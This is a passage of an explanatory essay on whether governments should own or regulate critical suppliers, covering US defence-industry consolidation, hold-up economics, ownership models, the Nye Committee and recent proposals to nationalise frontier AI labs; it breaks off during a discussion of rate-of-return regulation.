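# Public Ownership or Regulated Private Supply of Critical Technology: Defence and Frontier AI

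## Why governments come to depend on a few suppliers, and what they can do about it

A state can secure a technology it cannot do without through public ownership or regulated private supply. Under public ownership, the state owns the factory, laboratory or company that makes the product. Under regulated private supply, the maker stays in private hands, and the law limits what it may charge and whom it may refuse. Governments can also rely on competition between private firms, and most combine all three.

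For most public purchases, the choice between public ownership and regulated private supply hardly matters. An army can get boots, bread and diesel from dozens of firms, and if one raises its prices, officials can buy from another. But a country may have only one or two companies that can build a nuclear submarine, a fighter engine or a uranium enrichment plant. Since 2025, governments have also come to rely on the most capable AI models, which a handful of companies develop. A critical supplier is a firm whose product the state needs and cannot soon get from anyone else.

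### Essential and irreplaceable

That definition requires a product to be essential and to have no substitute, two conditions that people often confuse. Diesel is essential to an army, but many refineries sell it. Governments also buy many products of little importance that only one seller can supply.

US procurement law lets an agency award a sole-source contract, meaning one without competition, when only one responsible firm can supply the product and no other type of product will do. The rule depends only on whether substitutes exist. The Congressional Research Service's *Noncompetitive Federal Contract Awards* (2026) lists purchases that qualify, including brand-name goods, electricity from a local utility, and a program that emergency managers use to plan hurricane evacuations. In fiscal year 2025 federal agencies committed about $793 billion to contracts. They awarded almost $278 billion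 of this, or 35 per cent, without full and open competition, including more than $199 billion under the "only one responsible source" rule.

Those sums cover every federal agency, not defence alone, and they rest on the agencies' own judgement. The Department of Labor once declared that only the existing operator of a job-training centre in Kentucky was capable of running it. The department gave rivals eight days to come forward but signed the contract before the deadline. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), upheld a rival's protest.

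Having no substitute is also a matter of degree, because a large state could replace almost any supplier given ten years and enough money. The procurement blog Acquisition Talk argues in *What's missing from analysis of competition in the defense industry?* (2022) that a buyer who deals with one firm is safe as long as it can switch without undue harm. On that view, dependence is better measured by the money and time needed to switch than by the number of sellers.

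### How dependence arises in defence

A warship maker can export only with official permission, so the federal government is effectively its only customer, according to the White House's *Strengthening the United States' Defense Industrial Base* (2026), a chapter of the president's annual economic report. The chapter draws heavily on Rogerson's *Economic Incentives and the Defense Procurement Process* (1994). One customer with small, irregular orders can support only a few sellers, and when its budget shrinks, they merge. The Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) cites a finding that defence mergers ran at $10–11 billion a year during spending downturns, compared with $4.5 billion during the nine years of growth after 2001.

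High fixed costs keep newcomers out. The Heritage Foundation (2022), a conservative think tank, puts the price of a shipyard that can build submarines in the billions of dollars, not counting the cost of learning the contracting rules. A missile maker must buy enough land to keep explosives at a safe distance and must blast-proof its buildings. Key workers also need security clearances, which few people hold. Much of the equipment and skill is too specialised to use profitably in other markets. The Pentagon often wants small batches of castings and forgings in unusual materials, for example, and the market for them is too small for a second foundry to recover its costs.

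The length of programmes may be the most important reason governments come to depend on a few suppliers. Major US weapons programmes now take about 12 years on average from their start to a first usable capability. Firms compete hard at the beginning. According to the Department of Defense, the losers then face years without a comparable contract, cannot afford to keep a design team idle, and leave the field. The winner keeps the tooling and the experience. Analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that does research for the Pentagon, observe that firms may compete only for the development contract. The government then negotiates production prices with a single supplier, perhaps many years later, and the supplier earns more than a competitive return. The analysts stress that neither side has done anything improper.

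Intellectual property rules can deepen this dependence. Under US rules, rights in technical data go largely to whoever paid for the development, and this applies down to the smallest separable component. A system that taxpayers mostly funded may therefore contain a few privately developed parts whose drawings the government cannot show to other firms. Officials call this "Swiss cheese" data rights, because the gaps prevent rivals from bidding to maintain or upgrade the whole system. The GAO has examined such problems on the F-35 and F/A-18 fighters, the Littoral Combat Ship and the Virginia-class submarine. According to the trade newsletter Defense Daily, it concluded that the Pentagon has no comprehensive strategy for dealing with them.

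Civilian firms cannot easily step in either. Before 1993, firms with both civilian and military business received roughly two-thirds of US spending on major weapon systems, and pure defence specialists received about 5 per cent. The White House says the specialists now receive 60 per cent and commercial firms, excluding aerospace companies, 9 per cent.

### From 51 prime contractors to 5

The best-known measure of American dependence is the fall in the number of prime contractors, the firms that deal directly with the government. In 1993, at a meeting the industry calls the "Last Supper", the deputy secretary of defence told the heads of the big contractors that he expected half of their companies to be gone within five years. Officials feared that a shrinking budget could not support them all, and according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What's Left of the Defense Industry*, they encouraged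 firms to merge. According to the Department of Defense, the number of aerospace and defence prime contractors fell from 51 in the 1990s to 5: Lockheed Martin, Raytheon (now RTX), General Dynamics, Northrop Grumman and Boeing.

That figure comes from a federal commission that reported in 2002. The GAO's *Defense Industrial Base* (2023) repeats it, and the White House made essentially the same claim in April 2026 without a new count. The figure describes a wave of mergers that had ended by the early 2000s. The department's own breakdown by weapon covers later years and is more useful.

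| Weapon type | US contractors, 1990 | 1998 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Expendable launch vehicles | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Tactical wheeled vehicles | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Strategic missiles | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Torpedoes | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Helicopters and other rotary-wing aircraft | 4 | 3 | 3 |

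The columns total 62, 31 and 25, counting a firm once for each weapon it makes. So 31 of the 37 places lost had gone by 1998. Surface ships are the main exception, since three of the five builders left in 1998 have gone since then. The decline in aircraft began much earlier. Birkler (2003), for the research organisation RAND, counted 11 prime contractors for military aircraft in 1960 and three at the time of writing.

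The blog Acquisition Talk objects that the table leaves out newcomers. The launch category covers only expendable rockets, so it excludes SpaceX, whose rockets are reusable. The objection is fair for launch and satellites, which many commercial firms have entered, but weaker for surface warships, where the blog names no newcomer.

The five firms look less dominant by share of contract money. They account for about 30 per cent of the $445.1 billion that the Pentagon committed to contracts in fiscal year 2024, with Lockheed Martin alone at 11 per cent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on contractors. The Pentagon depends on them for particular products. It awards some 50–60 per cent of its contract money through competition, but for major weapons the historical range is 15–40 per cent.

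It is less clear that consolidation has cost the taxpayer much. The Department of Defense concedes that studies have found no strong correlation between consolidation and higher programme prices, though it worries about innovation and supply in a crisis. The White House argues from theory that weak competition makes inflated mark-ups more likely. The correlation with prices may not be strong because a sole buyer has bargaining power too.

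### Hold-up

Economists have a fairly exact account of what a supplier can demand from a buyer who cannot leave. Hart's Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), starts from the fact that real contracts are incomplete, meaning that the parties cannot foresee and settle every circumstance that may arise. The owner of an asset has residual control, the right to decide on any use that the contract does not specify. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986), which founded this theory, treats buying a firm as buying these residual rights, which the seller then loses.

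Hart gives the example of a power plant that locates next to a coal mine. Ten years later, the ash content of the coal turns out to matter, but the contract does not cover it. The mine can demand a high price for cleaner coal, because hauling coal from elsewhere would cost the plant a great deal. This is hold-up, where one side commits itself and the other uses the resulting dependence to extract better terms. Those terms can concern price, quality, delivery dates or, as in the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, how the buyer may use the product.

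Suppose a government values a system at 100 and it costs 60 to make. Several firms could build it, so competition pushes the price towards 60 and the government gains 40. The government picks one firm, trains its crews on the system and connects other equipment to it. A rival could still make an equivalent for 60, but the government would have to spend another 30 to redo the training and connections, so switching would cost 90 in all. When the next order comes, the supplier can ask for up to 90. If the two sides bargain as equals, they split the 30 they would jointly lose if the government switched, and the price settles at 75.

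| Situation | Highest price the supplier can get | Price if both bargain as equals |
|---|---|---|
| Before the buyer commits itself | 60 | 60 |
| After adoption; replacement costs 30 | 90 | 75 |
| After adoption; replacement impossible | 100 | 80 |
| System worth 1,000 to the buyer; replacement costs 30 | 90 | 75 |
| System worth 1,000 to the buyer; replacement impossible | 1,000 | 530 |

If *v* is the system's value to the buyer, *c* is the cost of production and *s* is the cost of replacing the supplier, the highest price the supplier can charge is the smaller of *v* and *c* + *s*. With equal bargaining power, the price is *c* plus half the smaller of *v* − *c* and *s*. It is useful to keep the two conditions separate because making the system ten times more valuable does not change the price as long as the buyer can replace the supplier for 30. If replacement is impossible, only the system's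 value limits the price.

An overcharge only transfers money from one party to the other. The larger loss comes from what people do to avoid it. Suppose the government also had to spend 30 on training and connections when it first adopted the system. At a price of 60, it gains 10 by adopting. At 75 it loses 5, so if it expects the higher price and no firm compensates it in advance, it will pass up a system that was worth having. In Hart's case, the power plant locates halfway between several mines instead of next to one, which raises its transport costs.

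A supplier that expects to earn an extra 15 on the second order can afford to bid 45 for the first. The government then pays a total of 120 for two systems that cost 120 to make, so a low opening bid is poor evidence that the programme will be cheap.

The state can also hold up the supplier. Suppose that 40 of the 60 is the cost of a plant that the firm has already built and that no other customer can use. The firm would now rather accept any price above 20 than close, so the government could push the price down towards 20. The White House warns that once a contractor has invested, the department can seek a lower price or threaten to walk away, and that firms that fear this may never invest. The Navy did walk away in 2025, when it cancelled every Constellation-class frigate on which work had not started, after the first ship fell three years behind. A remedy that gives the state too much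 bargaining power may therefore leave it without a supplier.

### The range of remedies

In order of increasing state control, the main instruments are these:

- Ordinary contract: the state buys on agreed terms and has only the rights that the contract gives it.
- Compulsory order: the law obliges a firm to accept the state's order and put it ahead of others, as Title I of the US Defense Production Act allows, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on the industrial base.
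- Price and service regulation: a public regulator sets a private firm's prices and obliges it to serve customers on fair terms.
- Equity stake or golden share: the state becomes a part-owner, or holds a special share with a veto over listed company decisions, whatever its financial stake.
- Government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) plant: the state owns the plant or laboratory and pays a private firm a fee to run it.
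- State-owned enterprise: the state owns all or most of a company that still runs as a business.
- Government department: public employees make the product themselves, on the public budget and under a minister's orders.

Nationalisation is the transfer of a private firm or its assets to state ownership. Some writers use "soft nationalisation" to mean growing state control over firms that remain privately owned.

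An ordinary contract protects the government only as far as its terms reach. In the example, a contract that fixes the price of later orders at 60 stops the supplier from asking 75, but the supplier can still bargain over any change that nobody foresaw, and military requirements change constantly. A compulsory order removes the supplier's threat to withhold the product, but it helps less when the government wants something the firm has not yet designed.

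Under regulation, a regulator sets the price by ruling instead of bargaining. The regulator has to know that the system costs 60, and the firm knows the cost better than anyone. If the firm can make a cost of 70 look plausible, the price will be 70. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) add in *The Proper Scope of Government* that any regulatory policy can be read as an incomplete contract, so the problem of missing terms remains.

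A government that owns 40 per cent of its supplier recovers 40 per cent of any overpayment through its shares. It gains a say in the company's decisions only if the shares carry votes or vetoes, and the Pentagon's $400 million stake in MP Materials, a producer of rare-earth metals, carries no votes. That deal also included a $150 million loan and a promise to buy the company's output. Much of its effect was to reassure the supplier, which went on to raise $1 billion from private lenders and investors.

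Owning the plant addresses the cause of hold-up because it gives the government residual control, the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. The government can order production to continue and dismiss a manager who refuses. Hart points out, however, that an indispensable manager can still demand a huge pay rise as an employee, in which case the purchase gains the government little. Nationalising a company may therefore not end hold-up where the product depends more on a few scarce specialists than on machinery.

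Public ownership also weakens the incentive to find savings. Suppose a manager could work out a way to make the system for 50 instead of 60. A private owner on a fixed-price contract would keep the whole saving of 10. A public manager would need the state's permission to use the idea and, bargaining as an equal, would get 5, or less if the state could use it without her. If the effort of working out the idea is equivalent to a loss of 7, only the private owner will make it. But the private owner will also adopt the cheaper method if it makes the system worth 8 less to the buyer, as long as the contract does not forbid it.

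The choice between public ownership and private supply depends on whether the state can set out what it wants in a contract. Hart and colleagues conclude that private firms should make weapons, because the buyer can specify their performance and innovation matters greatly. They would keep the armed forces and nuclear weapons in public hands. A government can dismiss a general it suspects of treason, but it would have to wait for a clear breach of contract before acting against a private owner, and by then it might be too late. These conclusions come from a model, and the article offers no data on defence.

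Competition policy leaves ownership alone and aims to lower the cost of switching suppliers. If the government pays to keep a second supplier in business, and this cuts the switching cost from 30 to 10, the equal-bargaining price falls from 75 to 65. The price saving alone justifies this if keeping the second supplier costs less than 10 per system, and a government may pay more as insurance against a fire, a strike or a war. *From DAS to WAS* (2025), published on the procurement-law site Inside Government Contracts, explains that in November 2025 the Pentagon ordered guidance that will require at least two qualified sources for critical parts of a programme unless officials grant a waiver.

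### Four positions

Advocates of public ownership argue that contracts for the most critical products will always have too many gaps, and that the state is protected against unforeseen events only if it owns the supplier and so can decide whatever the contract doesn't cover. State ownership is common in the defence industry. In 2021, seven of the world's 15 largest defence firms by revenue were Chinese state-owned enterprises, and another seven were private American firms.

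Supporters of regulated private supply accept that the state needs power over prices and which orders are filled first, but they want to keep the private owner's incentive to invent and cut costs. The White House, which has an interest in defending the American model, argues that state-dominated defence industries suffer from corruption and a lack of market discipline. Supporters have to show that a regulator can learn enough about a firm to regulate it effectively.

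Advocates of competition and ordinary contracts argue that governments cause much of their own dependence by over-specifying requirements, leaving long gaps between orders and being careless about data rights. In their view, a government that bought better could make it easier to switch suppliers, and would then need neither a regulator nor a nationalised firm. This works only where the market has room for more than one producer, and whether frontier AI does is disputed.

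Under a mixed solution, the government owns the capacity that is hardest to replace or specify and leaves the rest to private firms. The United States already does this in part, keeping government-owned arsenals and depots alongside private contractors. The Department of Defense says that when too few firms want its business, it can go without the product, subsidise a private supplier or build the capacity in its own plants. Going without can cause a mission to fail, and the department has found that subsidies and public plants often provide limited capability at a higher overall cost.

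## The case for public ownership

American critics of the arms industry demanded public ownership long before anyone demanded it for AI. In 1934 the US Senate set up a committee under Gerald Nye of North Dakota to investigate weapons makers. It questioned nearly 200 witnesses, according to the Boston Public Library, and all seven members agreed that the industry needed strict control. In the Nye Committee's *Report on Government Manufacture of Munitions* (1936), four of the seven also called for government ownership of much of it. In a 1969 *New York Times* article, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith called for nationalising the big defence firms.

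Calls for public ownership reached AI in 2023, when the AI strategist Charles Jennings urged the United States "to nationalize key parts of AI", as *What AI nationalization could really look like* recounts. Two stronger versions followed in 2026. In August, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders made a conditional proposal in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). That October, the journalist Spencer Ackerman called for nationalization without conditions in his column *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), and said the owners should get nothing.

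| Who | What the state would own | What the present owners would get |
|---|---|---|
| Nye Committee majority, 1936 | Plant for all warships, gun forgings, shells and armour plate, and for the Army's powder and small arms | A price for their plant, if the government bought it instead of building its own |
| Galbraith, 1969 | Any firm that depends on government business beyond a set level | US government bonds in exchange for their shares |
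| Schneier and Sanders, 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic, if financial markets reject them | No "golden parachute" |
| Ackerman, 2026 | The AI companies | Nothing |

Some well-known figures in the debate expect state control without campaigning for it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted in a 2024 memo that by 2026 or 2027 Washington would be asking whether it needed its own Manhattan Project for AI, and that it would go ahead. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, has been telling other technology executives that "we're going to be nationalized", according to Fortune (2026), but he means it as a warning. By contrast, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sees merit in the idea but doubts it will happen. He told an audience he had long thought it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", as Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government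 Will Nationalize AI* reports, where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI with the full range of human abilities. He also told them that nationalisation did not seem very likely "on the current trajectory", according to Futurism.

### When the supplier can refuse

Advocates start from the fact that contracts leave some decisions open. If the owner makes those decisions, they argue, the state should be the owner when it cannot do without the product. The Nye Committee could point to the case of Bethlehem, which during the First World War would build ships for the government only at a commercial profit. The government signed contracts on which Bethlehem's profits averaged 22 per cent of cost, and after the war it accused the company of fraud. A special master, appointed by a court to hear evidence, found none. In his view the government had signed "with open eyes", because it needed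 Bethlehem and had no power to make an unwilling company perform.

The master also compared these profits with the even higher ones shipbuilders had earned in peacetime, such as about 37 per cent on one cruiser. The committee had first put those figures on record, so its evidence against the shipbuilders helped one of them defend its wartime gains.

An alternative to public ownership is to give the government emergency powers over private firms. The War Department had drafted a bill that would let the president fix prices, requisition products and license production. The Nye Committee's *Report on War Department Bills S. 1716-S. 1722* (1936) gave two reasons for doubting that it would work. The first is that industry controls production and can in effect go on strike, while the government is in no position to run the factories itself. The second is that the agencies using the powers would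 have to recruit people from industry, who would probably sympathise with the firms. Also, only the firms know their true costs, and in a war nobody has time to check them.

The Bethlehem case supports public ownership less clearly than the committee thought. The master reasoned that seizing the shipyards would have been useless because the government needed the company's organisation as well as its buildings. So a state that waits for an emergency before taking over gets the shipyards without the organisation needed to run them. The committee's majority wanted the government to own its plants in peacetime and staff them with technicians on salaries comparable to those in private industry. Ackerman's plan includes no such preparation. He would rely on the Defense Production Act, although the Act's best-known power only gives the government's orders priority.

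### What each owner would do: a model

Hart and colleagues set out to determine when public ownership is worth its main cost, the weaker incentive to find improvements.

In their model, the government pays a manager to run a facility, such as a prison or an arms factory. A contract fixes the price of a basic version of the service. The manager can then make two kinds of effort that the contract cannot specify. Effort *e* on cutting costs saves *c*(*e*) but lowers the quality of the service by *b*(*e*). Effort *i* on improving quality adds *β*(*i*), after deducting what the improvement costs to carry out. With effort also measured in money, the total gain over the basic service is:

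*c*(*e*) − *b*(*e*) + *β*(*i*) − *e* − *i*

Society does best if the manager increases each kind of effort until the last unit's total benefit equals its cost. But she stops when the last unit's benefit to her equals its cost, and ownership determines what she receives.

A private owner keeps all of any cost saving, while the government bears the resulting loss of quality. If she finds a way to improve quality, she earns nothing from it until the government agrees to pay, and if they bargain as equals she gets half the value.

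A public employee needs the government's consent for both kinds of change, so she has to take lost quality into account. A fraction *λ* of the value of these changes depends on her, and she gets half of that part. In the conditions below, *c*′ is the extra saving from one more unit of effort, and *b*′ and *β*′ are the corresponding changes in quality.

| | Effort on cutting costs | Effort on quality |
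|---|---|---|
| Best for society | *c*′(*e*) − *b*′(*e*) = 1 | *β*′(*i*) = 1 |
| Private owner | *c*′(*e*) = 1 | ½ *β*′(*i*) = 1 |
| Public employee | (*λ*/2) [*c*′(*e*) − *b*′(*e*)] = 1 | (*λ*/2) *β*′(*i*) = 1 |

The private owner cuts costs too much, because her condition omits *b*′, and does too little to improve quality. The public employee does too little to cut costs or improve quality, and she does less to improve quality than the private owner unless nobody can replace the employee (*λ* = 1).

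To see the sizes involved, suppose that *c*(*e*) = 12√*e*, *b*(*e*) = *e*/2, *β*(*i*) = 10√*i* and *λ* = 0.8.

| | Best for society | Private owner | Public employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort on cutting costs | 16 | 36 | 4 |
| Cost saved | 48 | 72 | 24 |
| Quality lost | 8 | 18 | 2 |
| Effort on quality | 25 | 6.25 | 4 |
| Quality gained | 50 | 25 | 20 |
| Total gain after effort | 49 | 36.75 | 34 |

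The private owner puts more than twice the ideal effort into cutting costs, and the public employee puts in a quarter of the ideal. In this example, each error reduces the net gain from cost-cutting from a possible 24 to 18. Private ownership does slightly better overall because the owner works harder on quality.

Suppose each unit of cost-cutting effort destroys 1 of quality instead of 0.5. The private owner still puts in 36 units because she does not bear the loss. She saves 72, but 36 of lost quality and 36 of effort cancel the saving, and the total gain falls to 18.75. The public employee reduces her cost-cutting effort to about 2.9, and the total gain under public ownership is 30.7. With these figures, public ownership becomes the better choice once each unit of effort destroys more than about 0.6 of quality. But if quality improvements are also worth three times as much, private ownership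 is better again, with a total gain of about 169 against 159.

Hart and colleagues prove the general version of this. Costs are always lower under private ownership, while quality may be higher or lower. Public ownership is better when savings come almost entirely at the expense of quality and either improvements matter little or public employees are hard to replace. Private ownership is better when cost-cutting does little harm, or when there is little to save and public employees are easy to replace.

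Their preference for private weapons makers holds only if performance requirements in the contract can stop cost-cutting from damaging the weapon. An advocate of public ownership can argue that frontier AI does not meet this condition. The Pentagon can test whether a missile hits its target, but nobody has a comparable test that shows an AI model is safe. Frontier AI would then combine serious hidden damage with very valuable innovation, as in the last numerical case, and the economic model alone does not determine which matters more.

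Some evidence for public ownership comes from prisons. Private prisons in the United States cost perhaps 10 per cent less per prisoner, mostly because they pay guards less. Over 15 months, one private prison in Tennessee reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, while two comparable state prisons reported 21 and 51. The state's evaluators played down the gap because the prisons may have counted injuries differently, and three prisons are a very small sample. The figures fit the prediction that private owners cut quality where contracts are vague, but they can't confirm it.

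The model also leaves out contracts under which the government reimburses a supplier's costs. These contracts give a private owner little reason to save money, which reduces the main advantage of private ownership.

### Profit and foreign policy

So far the government in the model is honest and knows what it wants. The Nye Committee's larger charge was that arms companies had been shaping what governments wanted. In its *Report of the Special Committee on Investigation of the Munitions Industry* (1936), whose findings all seven members signed, the committee concluded that almost every American munitions company it investigated had at some time won foreign orders by what amounted to bribery. It found no record of any company helping a proposal to limit armaments, and many records of companies opposing such proposals.

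An agent for American shipbuilders at the 1927 Geneva naval conference claimed credit for its failure. The three largest yards then held cruiser orders worth $53.7 million, much of which a successful conference would have cut. Some years later, while Congress was considering a $617 million naval bill, the president of the Bath Iron Works asked a newspaper publisher to reprint a story about a Japanese threat, although another paper had already discredited the story. The War Department also encouraged companies to sell modern American weapons abroad so that they would still be in business for the next war.

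The members argued that companies with a financial interest in fear should not be free to spread it. They said the evidence did not show that arms makers had started wars by themselves, and that wars rarely have a single cause.

The majority did not think regulation would be enough. Congress had already limited profits on warships in 1934, and the majority was convinced that contractors were evading the limit by inflating their overheads. The majority also wanted to control the companies' dealings abroad, and argued that anyone who did so would in effect be managing the companies. It therefore preferred that the government own the plants openly.

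The three dissenters accepted every finding of fact but objected that the town around a government arms plant would lobby for full production whether or not the country needed the weapons. If the government resisted and let the plant stand idle, each shell would cost more. And in a war the country would have no private arms makers to fall back on. The majority replied that the government already made its own rifles and half of its warships, and that no officer had complained of having too many. Its plan called for plants just large enough for peacetime, with a stock of tools to install in private factories when war came. But public plants of the time made only part of what the services bought, so their record doesn't show how a town would behave if its plant were the country's only source of armour.

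Hart and colleagues reach much the same disagreement in a separate extension of their theoretical model. A corrupt politician will privatise too much, because a private buyer expects to profit from the future contract and so can afford a bigger bribe. A politician who wants to reward supporters with jobs will keep too much in public hands. Which danger is greater depends on the country, and they give no general answer.

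Later advocates have focused on lobbying. Stanton, in *Why It's Time to Nationalize the US Defense Industry*, takes up a 2005 proposal by Charlie Cray and Lee Drutman to turn the big contractors into non-profit bodies under federal charters. They would then have no shareholders to lobby for, and Congress could ban them from lobbying. The Stimson Center's *Is nationalizing the defense industry such a bad idea?* also lists reduced lobbying as a benefit of full or partial public ownership. However, a charter would not remove the dissenters' local lobby, because voters in a factory town would still have a representative in Congress.

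### Private firms that live on public money

Galbraith thought that the big contractors had already become part of the government. Time's *The Troubled Blue Yonder* quotes him as writing that "the large, specialized defense contractors are really public firms". In the 1960s Lockheed, McDonnell and North American each made three-quarters or more of their sales to the military and the space programme. Galbraith considered it absurd for such companies to call themselves free enterprise. He thought the state should buy out a firm's shareholders once the firm depended on the government beyond a certain level.

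*Time* saw some logic in public ownership, because a state owner could keep skilled design teams together when orders were scarce. That would directly address one cause of dependence, the break-up of losing bidders' design teams. The state would have to pay for idle engineers, but it already pays for them indirectly when it has only one bidder left.

Although Lockheed depended on one customer, it remained private in the sense that matters to Hart and colleagues, because its owners decided whatever its contracts left open and kept the savings on fixed-price orders. Acquisition Talk's *Are defense firms really public firms?* (2018) also argues, on practical grounds, that nothing would slow the arrival of new technology more than nationalising the whole industry. Stanton had already offered a reply, citing a 2006 National Defense University study which found that equipment in retail, finance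 and telecommunications was becoming both better and cheaper, and that this remained uncommon in defence. Private ownership had therefore not brought quick adoption either, but the study does not show that a state-owned industry would have been quicker.

Galbraith's test would exclude today's frontier labs, since most of their customers are businesses and private individuals. The Nye majority used a different test, which would probably have excluded them too. It exempted aircraft makers, although they depended almost entirely on government orders and subsidies, because aeroplanes and engines were "still rapidly developing arts". It wanted the state to make products whose designs had settled, such as shells and armour plate. By that reasoning, AI is a poor candidate for nationalisation while it keeps changing this fast.

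### Loyalty before low cost

Some of the state's work should not be judged by its efficiency. The economist Oliver Williamson argued in 1999 that certain tasks, with foreign affairs as his leading example, require probity above all, by which he meant loyalty and honesty towards the government that gives the orders. A diplomat who saves money by reporting less, or who bargains with her own minister over each new instruction, does harm that can't be measured in money. Williamson thought that a public agency suits such work because it has flat pay, secure jobs and many rules, which look like weaknesses elsewhere. Its staff gain little from cutting corners and expect to still be there to face the consequences.

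Hart and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about diplomacy using the theory of hold-up. If a private company ran American foreign policy under contract and Russia then renounced communism, the government would want a new policy at once. The contractor could charge for every change, whereas a civil servant could not, because the government could easily replace them.

Hart and colleagues argue that the government could not auction the foreign policy contract in advance for the full amount that bidders expected to extract later, because no bidder would have enough money. A bank would not lend it either, since the contractor could then threaten not to collect from the government unless the bank reduced the debt.

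Loyalty is the strongest ground for public ownership, and also the narrowest. Williamson regarded the public agency as a last resort, for use when markets, private firms and regulation all do worse. A state could also do the work that requires loyalty itself and buy the equipment, as it does when its soldiers fire privately made missiles. Advocates of nationalising AI have to show that with AI the state cannot divide the work this way, because the product makes its own judgements and its maker trains it to make them. Ackerman comes close to this argument in calling AI a "sovereignty question". But the argument also depends on the quality of the government, since a loyal lab would obey a bad one just as readily.

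### Labs that race each other

The newest argument for public ownership is about safety. Schneier and Sanders point out that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic feared what companies such as Google would do with AI and promised to develop it for humanity's benefit. They argue that the market then turned both labs into the kind of company their founders had feared. If competition overrides good intentions, replacing a lab's managers would not help, and its ownership would have to change.

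Ackerman relies on what the labs' own staff say. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He was responding to Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic because he believed the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Ackerman also attacks a draft law, promoted by Anthropic, that would let regulators block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or to do $1 billion of damage. He reads this as permission to harm up to 50 people, which is unfair because a threshold for banning a product does not make smaller harms acceptable. The threshold does show, however, how late the company would let the state step in.

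Outsiders cannot judge whether such warnings are sincere or meant to impress investors, as Ackerman admits. That is a good reason to let the state look inside the labs, but a regulator with inspection powers could do this without public ownership. Jennings has talked of nationalisation, but he proposed a "Humane AI Commission" and has mainly pressed for government oversight. Supporters of such oversight ask who should decide when a system has become too powerful for its maker to release on its own judgement. The question became more urgent when Anthropic limited the release of Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses.

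In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the free-market R Street Institute, Adam Thierer answers that every great technological change brings calls for central control or state ownership, always on the same grounds. That pattern is a reason to be suspicious of such calls, but it does not show that the current concerns are unfounded.

A more damaging objection is that nationalisation would not end the race. If the state took over OpenAI and Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese labs would still be competing. States race each other too, and Aschenbrenner expected Washington to take charge largely to stay ahead of China. Schneier and Sanders want a public owner to limit training according to its cost and benefit to the public, but they also say that Chinese and open-source developers are only a few months behind. A public lab that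 slowed down would soon lose its lead. Advocates can answer that a lead of a few months helps safety only if a single owner holds it, because when two rival labs are ahead, neither can pause without letting the other pass. For that to work, the state would have to take over every leading American lab, which is much more than Schneier and Sanders propose.

### Taking over a lab that fails

Schneier and Sanders argue that the government should step in when AI labs collapse, rather than take over a thriving company. OpenAI and Anthropic both filed in June 2026 to sell shares to the public, but Schneier and Sanders doubt that either can make a lasting profit. A frontier model is expensive to train and loses its value within months, when a better one appears. The leading models perform much alike, which keeps prices low, and competitors give similar ones away. If investors come to share these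 doubts, the labs will collapse and many people will lose something they find useful.

The proposal would split each AI company in two. Research and product development would become something like a national laboratory supervised by Congress, which already oversees about $200 billion a year in research and development. The data centres that run the models would operate like water or electricity utilities, with local or regional owners and regulated fees. Researchers would be paid in line with the civil service, and those who objected could leave. Public labs in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore are precedents, though none began as a takeover of a leading private company.

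This is a different argument from the one about dependence. If the best models are interchangeable and rivals give them away, neither lab is a critical supplier that can dictate terms to the government. The case then rests on the claim that AI is useful to the public even if nobody can profit from selling it. That is a respectable reason for public provision, but it would equally support buying the failed company's models and computers cheaply from its creditors. Some readers who commented on Schneier and Sanders' essay made this point, and added that someone else would buy these assets anyway. Others called the plan a bailout. Schneier and Sanders rule out generous payouts to executives and investors, but taxpayers would still take on a business that had just failed to cover its costs.

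In June 2026 Schneier and Sanders had opposed a milder form of state ownership, Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for the public to hold shares in AI companies, which became a Senate bill for a 50 per cent stake. *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) warned that companies would give up the shares expecting the government to protect its investment with favourable policies. Schneier and Sanders preferred to tax the companies' energy use and to build public AI alongside them. A government that owned a whole lab would have a larger investment to protect than one with half the shares. Schneier and Sanders count on democratic oversight to keep a public lab honest, but several of their readers doubted that the current administration would allow it.

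## The case for regulated private supply

Under regulated private supply, shareholders keep the company, but the law gives officials much of an owner's power. They can set the price, order production to continue and inspect the accounts.

Regulation can impose a duty to serve, which stops a supplier from withholding its product in protest at the price. American railways, electricity companies and telephone networks have worked under such rules for a century or more. It is hard for regulators to find out what the product really costs while leaving the company a reason to make it for less.

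### Two ways to set a price

The older method, rate-of-return regulation, adds up what the company needs to earn in a year:

*Revenue requirement = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed return × capital base)*

The capital base is the money the company has invested in plant and not yet written off. The regulator divides the total by expected sales to get a price.

In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed that a company will use more capital than the job needs if its regulator allows a higher return on capital than investors require. If the regulator allows 10 per cent and investors would accept 7, the company earns a surplus equal to 3 per cent of its capital. Given two plants that could serve its customers, it therefore has a reason to choose the one that needs more capital, even if the other would cost less overall.

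| | Lean plant | Capital-heavy plant |
|---|---|---|
| Capital base | 200 | 400 |
| Operating costs | 60 | 50 |
| Depreciation | 10 | 20 |
| Taxes | 4 | 4 |
| Allowed return (10 per cent) | 20 | 40 |
| Revenue requirement | 94 | 114 |
| Return investors require (7 per cent) | 14 | 28 |
| Surplus for shareholders | 6 | 12 |

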